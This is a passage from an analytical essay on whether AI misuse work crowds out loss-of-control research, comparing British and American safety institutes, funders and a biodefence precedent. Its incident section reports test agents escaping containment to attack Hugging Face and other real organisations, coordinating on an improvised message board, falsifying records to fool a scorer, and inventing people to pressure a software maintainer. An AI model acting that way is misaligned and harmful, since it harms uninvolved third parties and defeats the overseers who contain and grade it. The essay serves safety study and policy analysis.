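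| Loss of control in its remit | Named in 2023 and again in 2025 | Not named in the June 2025 instructions |
| Annual funding | Roughly $80 to $90 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many | Small, but with strong technical researchers |
| Leadership | An interim director from September 2025, a chief executive by December 2026 | Two directors gone in 2026, then an acting one |
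| Assessments of models | Still publishing in December 2026 | Publication halted in June 2026 |
| Power to make companies comply | None | None |

AISI's funding has also been more secure. In 2023 the government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, provided the need continued. That promise helps alignment research, which may take years to produce results, more than it helps tests of models about to be released.

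### Why did the two institutes diverge?

Money explains some of the difference. The Alignment Project alone is worth more than twice the American centre's annual funding. But Lutnick could have put loss of control on his list without spending anything, and defining a control incident would cost little. More money might not change the centre's work much, either. One bill in Congress would raise its funding to $20 million, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this would let it do roughly what it does now, a little better.

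Leadership changes damaged the American centre, but they came too late to explain its instructions, which Lutnick issued ten months before the White House removed Burns. AISI also had an interim director for a time, but its work on control continued.

Politics fits the timing better. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and he wanted the centre to help American companies. The removal of a director over his former employer, the missing web page and the halt in publication all look like decisions by politicians rather than results of misuse work taking over. The halt also applied to assessments of hacking and weapons risks. American politics seems to have weakened the public side of both kinds of research, so the centre's record is poor evidence for crowding out, even though its instructions closely match what crowding out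 would look like.

British ministers were under some of the same pressures. Kyle said in Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and he too dropped the word "safety" and the work on bias, but he kept loss of control in the remit. A government can evidently treat AI as a national security issue without limiting the subject to criminals and hostile states.

The founders' interests matter too. AISI's founders put loss of control in its first plan and then hired people from OpenAI and Google, some of whom presumably came because of that plan. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The people running the misuse programme were therefore the ones who might have done loss-of-control research without it, so it is hard to say whether the programme or their own interests produced the results. The American centre had Christiano,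 who was at least as interested in alignment, but he worked under ministers with other priorities.

Two institutes with so many differences between them are too few to isolate a single explanation. The American record shows that misuse capacity is not enough by itself, since a team with the right skills waited for permission or an emergency. The British record cannot show that misuse capacity was necessary, because AISI covered both misuse and loss of control from the start. It is plausible, though, that weapons and cyberattacks gave both governments a reason to set up a testing body and to keep it when the party in power changed, and that a body that survives can take up loss of control if its leaders want to and its ministers let them.

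### Access depends on the companies

Both institutes rely on companies to let them test models. The founding paper said AISI would depend on access to frontier systems for its research, would not be a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions about release. In his statement, Lutnick likewise told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers.

In September 2026 this arrangement failed for the first time with Anthropic. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had not submitted Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before its launch on 1 September, although it had given access to similar American organisations. Anthropic's reasons were unclear. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release just the previous week.

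The gap mattered because AISI had recently caught the previous version, Mythos 5, taking unauthorised actions. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic itself found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. That would be a large improvement, but AISI could not check it before release.

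Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 12 October the British government said access would continue. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan was very confident of testing the latest models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last, since Britain was "reliant on someone else's technology".

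A better mandate or a bigger budget would not have protected AISI from this. Members of Parliament have asked about legal powers several times. In July, Clark replied to one such question in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the government preferred to regulate most AI systems where people use them, through existing regulators. After the Hugging Face attack, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

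Losing access to models probably harms loss-of-control research more than misuse research. If a company withholds a model until release, evaluators can still attack its public safeguards afterwards, as criminals would. But they cannot use the public version to study the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, and they have missed the chance to test the model before the company's own staff start using it. Even normal pre-release access may come too late for that.

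## What did the 2026 agent incidents show?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real companies and people without being told to, while taking tests of their hacking ability. The tests were designed largely out of concern about criminal misuse, yet they produced some of the best evidence so far of models exceeding their authority. This supports the view that misuse work prepares for loss-of-control research, but the evaluators found most of the evidence by accident, after switching off protections that might have prevented the attacks.

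### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specific software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to work for days, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these have no solution because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag.

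Stuck agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

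The agents did not need the attack, even to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would review the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of them could have submitted the flag and passed.

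The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of a cluster of machines there. OpenAI staff found the activity through a security alert on 19 July and connected it the next day to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public.

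Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

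### What Anthropic and AISI found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own tests, and it found three incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that six runs were involved, four of which affected the same organisation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

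Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That isn't the chance that one of these models will attack an outsider when it can, because the total includes runs whether or not they offered a working route to a real company, and most may not have.

AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a hacking test. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

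Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages do not reliably measure propensity because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

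The three sets of incidents had different causes:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Filters against hacking | Off | Off | Off |
| Extent | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Did the agents know the targets were real? | Many reasoned that Hugging Face was outside the task | Testers had told them they were in a simulation | Unclear |
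| How people found out | Hugging Face's disclosure and an OpenAI security alert | A review of old runs | A security alert |

A second testing organisation reported further cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

After its own incident, AISI began to analyse it as a problem of alignment as well as cybersecurity, and to audit past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. Its hacking programme had therefore led to unplanned work on alignment.

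### What the hacking tests supplied

Anthropic tested its models for misalignment before release, but it acknowledged in its assessment of the incidents that these tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Tests built to measure hacking exposed the problem instead. Anthropic has since added new tests.

This is probably because hacking tests give a capable agent powerful tools and a hard goal, then leave it alone for hours or days. Earlier experiments on misbehaviour often used staged scenes, such as the fictional emails about an executive's affair. Sceptics could say that the model in those scenes was playing along, but nobody scripted the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

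The tests also produced unusually rich data. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and the contents of the message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, who had ranked most misuse research below preventing an AI takeover, was on contract to METR from Redwood Research. The researchers found that agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents. Agents had also falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the researchers detected was a small and obvious trial. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

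The incidents also changed at least one official estimate of risk. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic linked its greater uncertainty to how models behaved in hacking tests. The Next Web said most coverage focused on this rating and overlooked a more serious problem in the same document, a gap of about eleven months in the company's bioweapon filters. This suggests that attention to misalignment can also crowd out attention to misuse.

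But the behaviour also appeared outside hacking tests. OpenAI's agents left their first message for each other during training on 12 May, and by late May an internal team had seen both the messages and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The Decoder reports that METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. If enough people had been reading training records, researchers might have found the problem earlier and without a break-in at Hugging Face. The July tests made the problem impossible to ignore, but they contributed less than they would have by discovering it.

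### Why did nobody notice sooner?

A hacking test usually records whether the agent got the flag. If the agent gets it by attacking an uninvolved third party, its score may still go up. Evaluators who look only at scores can run a test thousands of times without learning how the agent behaved, even though the transcripts record it in detail.

This seems to be roughly what happened at Anthropic. The earliest of its incidents dated from April, but the company began its review only in late July, after OpenAI's announcement, so the evidence had been in its files for about three months. Wijk and colleagues' work suggests why companies don't routinely read everything. They used about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse roughly a week of activity, and still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes.

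OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its agents' reasoning in much of its training and internal coding, but did not run them on these hacking tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor would not have needed to be very sophisticated to detect it.

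Researchers can also learn less from these findings because they were accidental. AISI's test contained a mistake that in some runs led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its task. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, and OpenAI's figures fit this, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. To measure how much of the behaviour came from the broken tasks, researchers would need a planned experiment that compares the same model on solvable and unsolvable versions of a task.

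### How much of the danger came from the tests?

All three organisations had switched off the models' hacking filters, which is standard in tests of this kind. Wijk and colleagues did not study whether the filters would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the test conditions made the behaviour far more common, but weaker evidence that ordinary conditions are safe. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would attack something without those protections, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10. Even a few agents can matter, as in July, when a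 single agent found the working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for hundreds of others to use.

Better security would have removed much of this risk without affecting the measurement of capability. It is hard to run a hacking test without removing filters that block hacking, but a monitor that only alerts staff does not change the score. AISI had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, though it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

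Carry-over therefore had a drawback that its supporters rarely consider. These tests exposed outsiders at Hugging Face and on public software projects to some of the risk without giving them a say. A loss-of-control programme designed to provoke the same behaviour would at least have assumed from the start that the agents might try to escape.

The incidents still matter, even though the test conditions were artificial. AISI stressed that the public cannot get these models in the configurations it tested, and it saw no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. But AI companies run unreleased models internally, often with fewer protections than customers' versions have, so the July tests were fairly realistic for internal use, though not for ordinary use.

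### A failure of alignment or of security?

People who see the incidents as ordinary security failures can point to several lapses. OpenAI's test environment relied on software with unknown flaws, its staff did not connect early warnings, and Anthropic's partner left a connection open. The agents were also trying every way in, which is what people learn to expect from hacking tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Any organisation that runs powerful, untrusted software behind a weak barrier should expect trouble, whether or not the software is an AI model.

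An agent can be misaligned without malice, however, even while trying hard to finish its task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) applies the phrase "genie behavior" to AISI's cases, which suggests a wish granted in a way the person never wanted. Shah and colleagues use a narrower definition of misalignment that covers only harm a system knowingly causes. Much of the Hugging Face attack meets even that definition, because agents wrote that they were exceeding their task and carried on.

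Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so an agent that attacked a real company could have been acting on a false belief. But by Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then persuaded itself that they weren't. AISI's evidence on what its agents believed is mixed.

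OpenAI attributes the behaviour to both missing safeguards and training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and the training rewarded them for it. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose, which OpenAI believes began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams. The models had therefore learned habits that the July tests allowed them to act on. The agents would have stayed contained if they had stopped when their task proved impossible, or if the barrier had been sound.

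How much misuse work helps loss-of-control research depends a great deal on which explanation carries more weight. If these were mainly security failures, the experts who protect networks from criminals can do much of the work of containing agents. The record partly supports this, since security teams at OpenAI and AISI raised the alarm, and many of the repairs, such as tighter isolation and better logs, are familiar. But a stronger barrier doesn't change how a model behaves with access that its users have deliberately given it.

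If the 2026 incidents were mainly alignment failures, misuse work helped expose the problem but is less useful for fixing it. OpenAI now wants to reward models for asking questions or stopping safely when a task is broken, which has little to do with misuse. It is also training agents to distrust instructions from anyone without authority, after one agent overcame its doubts about attacking Hugging Face because another agent had written "GO" on the message board. If this training works, that should make models harder for criminals to hijack with hidden instructions too.

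The Hugging Face case seems to me a failure of both kinds, with the alignment failure the harder one to fix.

### Questions left out of the inquiry

The attack gave misalignment researchers unusual but limited access to a leading company. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had agreed in advance to answer seven questions. These did not include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Loss-of-control researchers need those answers more than another account of the break-in.

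The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say that, apart from the removals marked in the text, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

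One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. METR has since signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks. It can examine transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it, so it could look for the broader pattern that the OpenAI investigation could not.

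## Where did the money and the researchers go?

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, works for Redwood Research. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). The field has so few large funders and experienced researchers that misuse work could plausibly crowd out loss-of-control research.

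The available figures show little sign that misuse work has crowded out loss-of-control research by using up the money. By 2026, private funding for loss-of-control research was growing fast, and experienced researchers seem to have been scarcer than grants. The figures are much less useful for working out where those researchers would be working if there were less misuse work.

### Coefficient Giving's budget

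By about the time it changed its name, Coefficient Giving had spent more than $580 million on building a field of researchers studying the catastrophic risks of AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the couple's donations to all causes at more than $4 billion. The largest share went to global health and, based on these two figures, roughly a seventh went to AI safety.

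The $580 million is hard to divide between misuse and loss of control. It includes $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, when it was a little-known nonprofit laboratory. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* explains that the funder's early grants mainly supported young research centres and the training of new researchers, and left them a lot of freedom. A grant that trained someone in 2018 therefore paid for work on whichever risk that person later chose to study.

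Comparing the funder's AI safety grants with its biosecurity grants wouldn't solve the problem, because biosecurity money also pays for protection against natural epidemics, and some of the AI safety money paid for the hacking and biology tests that government institutes later used.

The funder's total budget isn't fixed, either. In November 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation were speeding up their giving, partly because they expected other donors to give much more in the coming years. The commitment to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell was $1 billion for 2026 alone. Stan reports that a further $40 billion a year in funding depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies.

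If Coefficient Giving had declined to fund a biology test, the money might have gone to malaria programmes or stayed in the foundation rather than going to alignment. Crowding out is more likely if the staff who choose AI grants have a fixed annual budget.

### The AI Safety Fund by subject

The AI Safety Fund, a smaller fund, has published a list of projects that anyone can sort by subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the fund. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, companies and philanthropists set it up in October 2023 with more than $10 million.

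The AI Safety Fund's first grants went to new ways of evaluating models, including red-teaming and benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited funding to research on deployed versions of models. This limit suits studies of what criminals could do with a public chatbot better than studies of unreleased models.

In December 2025 the fund announced 11 more grants, worth over $5 million in total and chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives only titles, which suggest this grouping:

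| Apparent subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| People using AI to do harm | Detecting protein-based biological threats (Caltech); red-teaming for biosecurity (Faculty AI); hacking with and without AI tools (Morgan State University); an uplift study (Nemesys Insights) |
| Dangerous abilities of agents | Hacking by agents that operate computers (University of Illinois); tasks that could enable large-scale harm (SecureBio) |
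| Oversight of agents | Monitors for scheming (Apollo Research); oversight of networks of agents (Institute for Decentralized AI) |
| Unclear from the title | The gap between safety and adversaries (FAR.AI); benchmarks for AI-designed experiments (FutureHouse); sanctions within groups of agents (University of Toronto) |

If only the clear cases count, four projects are about misuse and two are about loss of control. But the tests of agents could be relevant to both risks, and three titles are ambiguous, so between two and seven of the 11 projects could be about loss of control. The money could be split differently, but the announcement gives no amounts for individual projects.

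The mix also reflects the fund's call for proposals, which covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content. Researchers with ideas about, say, how training produces deceptive models had little reason to apply. A focus on misuse could plausibly narrow a field this way, but the fund is too small to have done so by itself. Its whole budget is about a sixteenth of one grant that Coefficient Giving made in 2026.

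### The European tender by risk

The European Commission divided its money by risk before spending it. In 2025 it advertised for contractors to help its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, to assess the dangers of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives a planned total of €9.08 million in six lots. A forum post aimed at safety researchers, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives amounts for four of them:

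| Lot | Planned amount | Share of €9.08 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | 22% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 20% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 13% |
| Sociotechnical risks, and shared software for testing agents | €2.28 million (the remainder) | 25% |

These shares are approximate. By July 2025 a tender listing, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), had an estimated value of €9.33 million.

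In the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), loss of control was to get as much money as weapons and about half as much as weapons and cyberattacks combined, so misuse had not displaced it. The Commission also requests much the same services for each risk: workshops to model how harm could happen, private tests, red-teaming and regular briefings. One lot pays for software that can test agents for several risks, so that money helps with both hacking and loss of control. None of the lots funds research on how to align a model.

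The winners of the weapons lot show how few suitable organisations there are. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that FAR.AI, which does research on AI safety more broadly, will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio (2026) lists itself and Nemesys Insights among the consortium's other members. All three had won grants from the AI Safety Fund two months earlier, and SecureBio already had a contract with the American testing centre.

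FAR.AI is the member whose work on weapons could most easily displace loss-of-control research, because its researchers could do either. SecureBio specialises in biology and would be unlikely to study deceptive models if the contract disappeared. Even at FAR.AI, the contract could help loss-of-control research if it pays for engineers who later work on the organisation's other projects.

The Commission's staff are similarly hard to assign to one risk. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A security engineer could work on criminal misuse or on AI agents escaping control, so staff backgrounds don't show which risk gets more attention.

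### The founding of Resolution

In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and from Timaeus, a small alignment research group, were starting a nonprofit called Sequent. They later renamed it Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads it.

Before anyone trains an AI system far more capable than people, Resolution wants good reasons to expect that it would be safe. Its founders argue that companies mostly react to problems as they appear, and so cannot say when their methods will fail. One of its approaches is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. The researchers hope to prove that, under stated assumptions, enough such training makes unsafe behaviour very unlikely. Timaeus contributes singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, which might show when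 during training an intervention would have the most effect. The founders also want AI systems to do much of the research, though they aren't confident that this will work in time.

Little of this would help stop criminals, and it is a very clear case of loss-of-control research. In July, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* described a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the group's need for computing power. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) calls it Coefficient Giving's largest grant for AI research to date.

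If Coefficient Giving pays the full grant, the amount will equal more than a quarter of the $580 million the funder had spent on AI safety over the previous decade. The founders had initially hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million. After years of attention to misuse, this funder was evidently still able and willing to support alignment on a large scale, although alignment might have received more money, or received it sooner, without that attention.

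### Did Resolution's founders change fields?

The founding of Resolution is better read as alignment researchers going back to their own subject than as a government testing institute losing its best people to alignment. Resolution names seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from AISI. Two of the three, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's Alignment Team. The third, Irving, had worked on alignment long before he joined the government. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. None of the seven came from a team that tests models for hacking or biological weapons.

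Irving's own experience at AISI fits crowding out better, because the institute's wider programme came to take up much of the time of one of the field's most experienced alignment researchers. In *Reflections on AISI* he recalls that when he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end, he was spending 20% of it on alignment and 80% across most of AISI's research teams.

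But that wider programme included research on controlling misaligned models, and Irving doesn't say how much of his time went to misuse. He says he left for family reasons, calls AISI his favourite job so far and has stayed on as an adviser. He had believed that most alignment research belonged inside AI companies, but while at AISI he came to think that independent groups had far more room to contribute.

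AISI also helped Resolution form. AISI's Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project, the fund for outside researchers, and had worked with Timaeus before the two groups merged to create Resolution. The founders cite that experience as one of their main reasons for merging. This partly supports the carry-over view if AISI would never have had an Alignment Team without the case for having government test AI for weapons and cyberattack risks.

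Moving three researchers from AISI to Berkeley doesn't add anyone to the field. Any gain will come from new staff and from what the founders can do with more money. Resolution aims to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time people within two years, and it admits that it may worsen a shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other new alignment groups. It pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, so it will do little to train new researchers. Resolution is meant to pass part of the grant on to other groups, which may reduce the harm to them.

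Loss-of-control research can be crowded out by other loss-of-control research. A small alignment group that loses its director to Resolution is no better off than if the director had left for a biosecurity programme, even if the move to Resolution benefits the field as a whole. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety projects, which suggests that the funder has more money for such projects than people to lead them.

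The founders argue that safety researchers in AI companies find it hard to resist "the draw towards urgent pre-ASI safety work", meaning work on the systems that come before superintelligence, and they give this as one reason for staying outside. Critics of misuse work would recognise this pressure. The founders don't mention misuse in particular, but filters and security for the next model are urgent in this way, and so are many tests for misalignment.

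### When can crowding out happen?

Misuse work can take a resource away from loss-of-control research only if both can use it and there isn't enough for both. Whether there is enough depends on the time period, since a shortage this year may be gone in three years.

| Resource | Who can use it? | Can the supply grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | Almost only misuse work | Yes, but this hardly affects loss of control |
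| Alignment theorists | Mainly loss-of-control work | Slowly |
| Research engineers | Both | Within a few years, partly from ordinary software work |
| Research managers | Both | Slowly, because they need experience |
| Computing power | Both | Quickly for a group with money, less so for a team with a fixed allowance |
| Early access to models | Both | Only if companies agree |

How much misuse hiring harms loss-of-control research depends partly on how easily new people can enter the field. Suppose a new misuse programme hires 50 people, of whom 30 are virologists and network-security specialists with no interest in alignment. The other 20 are research engineers, and half of them would otherwise have worked on loss of control, so that field is short of 10 engineers in the first year. If its employers can train eight replacements from the software industry, the lasting loss is two engineers,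 but if they can find only two replacements, it is eight.

Losing managers is probably a bigger worry than losing engineers. Resolution describes the shortage as one of people experienced enough to join a founding team, and nobody can train a research director in a year. Losing a director could also leave several junior researchers without a supervisor.

The harm also depends on whether loss-of-control research has enough work for people to do. Irving recalls that when AISI began its research on AI control, no developer had control measures in place, so the staff had to invent defences and then attack them. Testers of misuse safeguards could attack real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using control monitors. Control research may therefore have lost less when a misuse team hired an engineer in 2024 than when it hired one in 2026.

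Some resources can be shared without being used up, such as a finished test environment, which a second team can copy at almost no cost. Early access to an unreleased model is only partly like this, because time with the model is limited. If an institute has ten days and spends seven testing the model's hacking ability, it has three left for propensity tests. But both teams can use the secure computers that persuaded the company to hand over the model. Resolution expects that companies may refuse to share their best models with outsiders who haven't invested heavily in security, and it wants to spread the cost of that security over many projects. An institute that has already paid for such security for weapons-related tests could let its alignment researchers use it.

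### What happened when biodefence money arrived

American microbiologists had a similar argument two decades ago, with much better data. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the US government greatly increased spending on defences against biological weapons. In March 2005 the journal *Science* published an open letter from 758 microbiologists to Elias Zerhouni, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. The microbiologists argued that the new priority had drawn money, institutions and researchers away from basic work on bacteria and other microbes.

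They compared the grants awarded in the fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that received the new money, replied within two weeks. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) objected that the later period was eight months shorter, which makes any fall look larger. This is true, but dividing by the length of each period doesn't remove the fall:

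| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in the letter | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely biological weapons | 33 | 497 | up 1,500% | about 17 times as many |
| Microbes used as laboratory models | 490 | 289 | down 41% | down 32% |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | down 27% | down 16% |

(A change from 33 to 497 is in fact a rise of about 1,400%.)

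NIAID's more serious objection was to the letter's sample, which consisted of grants reviewed by four panels. By 2004, NIAID was funding grants on the workings of bacteria from 30 panels, up from 21 in 2000. If applications had moved to the newer panels, the microbiologists would have recorded a decline that hadn't happened.

NIAID's own figures show money for other subjects growing alongside biodefence:

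| | 2000 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIAID biodefence budget | $33 million | $1,658 million | about 50 times as much |
| NIAID budget for everything else | $1,744 million | $2,646 million | up 52% |
| NIH budget outside biodefence | $17,771 million | $26,728 million | up 50% |
| NIAID research grants outside biodefence | 3,168 | 3,280 (estimate) | up 4% |

So funding for NIAID's other research kept pace with the rest of NIH, but the number of grants hardly grew. It reached 3,478 in 2003, then fell by about 6% in two years. NIAID blamed the rising cost of each grant when its budget was no longer growing quickly.

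These totals don't refute the letter, because they cover all of NIAID's subjects, including immunology and viruses, while the microbiologists were writing about bacteria and similar organisms. NIAID replied that the number of grants on the workings of bacteria had also risen sharply after the biodefence money arrived. But NIAID counted all such grants, and the biodefence budget presumably paid for some of them.

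The labels were also unreliable. From 2003, NIAID used biodefence money to pay for some existing research on anthrax and plague, which freed general funds for other microbes, so part of the growth in biodefence was just a change of label. The biodefence list also included more than 50 organisms, among them the causes of tuberculosis and salmonella infections, which the letter itself had named as important for public health. Tests of hacking agents are similarly difficult to classify as work on misuse or loss of control.

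NIAID mainly argued that the money was additional. It said the government had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion on biodefence research and would have given the money to the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security if NIH hadn't received it. The sum is roughly right. NIAID's tables list $1,162 million for 2003, plus $371 million for buildings, although $187 million of this had been there the year before. But nobody had to decide where the money would go if NIH didn't receive it, and the claim that it would have gone to another department came from the agency that benefited. The signatories also had an interest, since they reviewed and received NIH grants.

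Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 NIH scientists joined the criticism and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers. In *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, Miller compared the two sides' data and concluded that it was "certainly not a clear picture".

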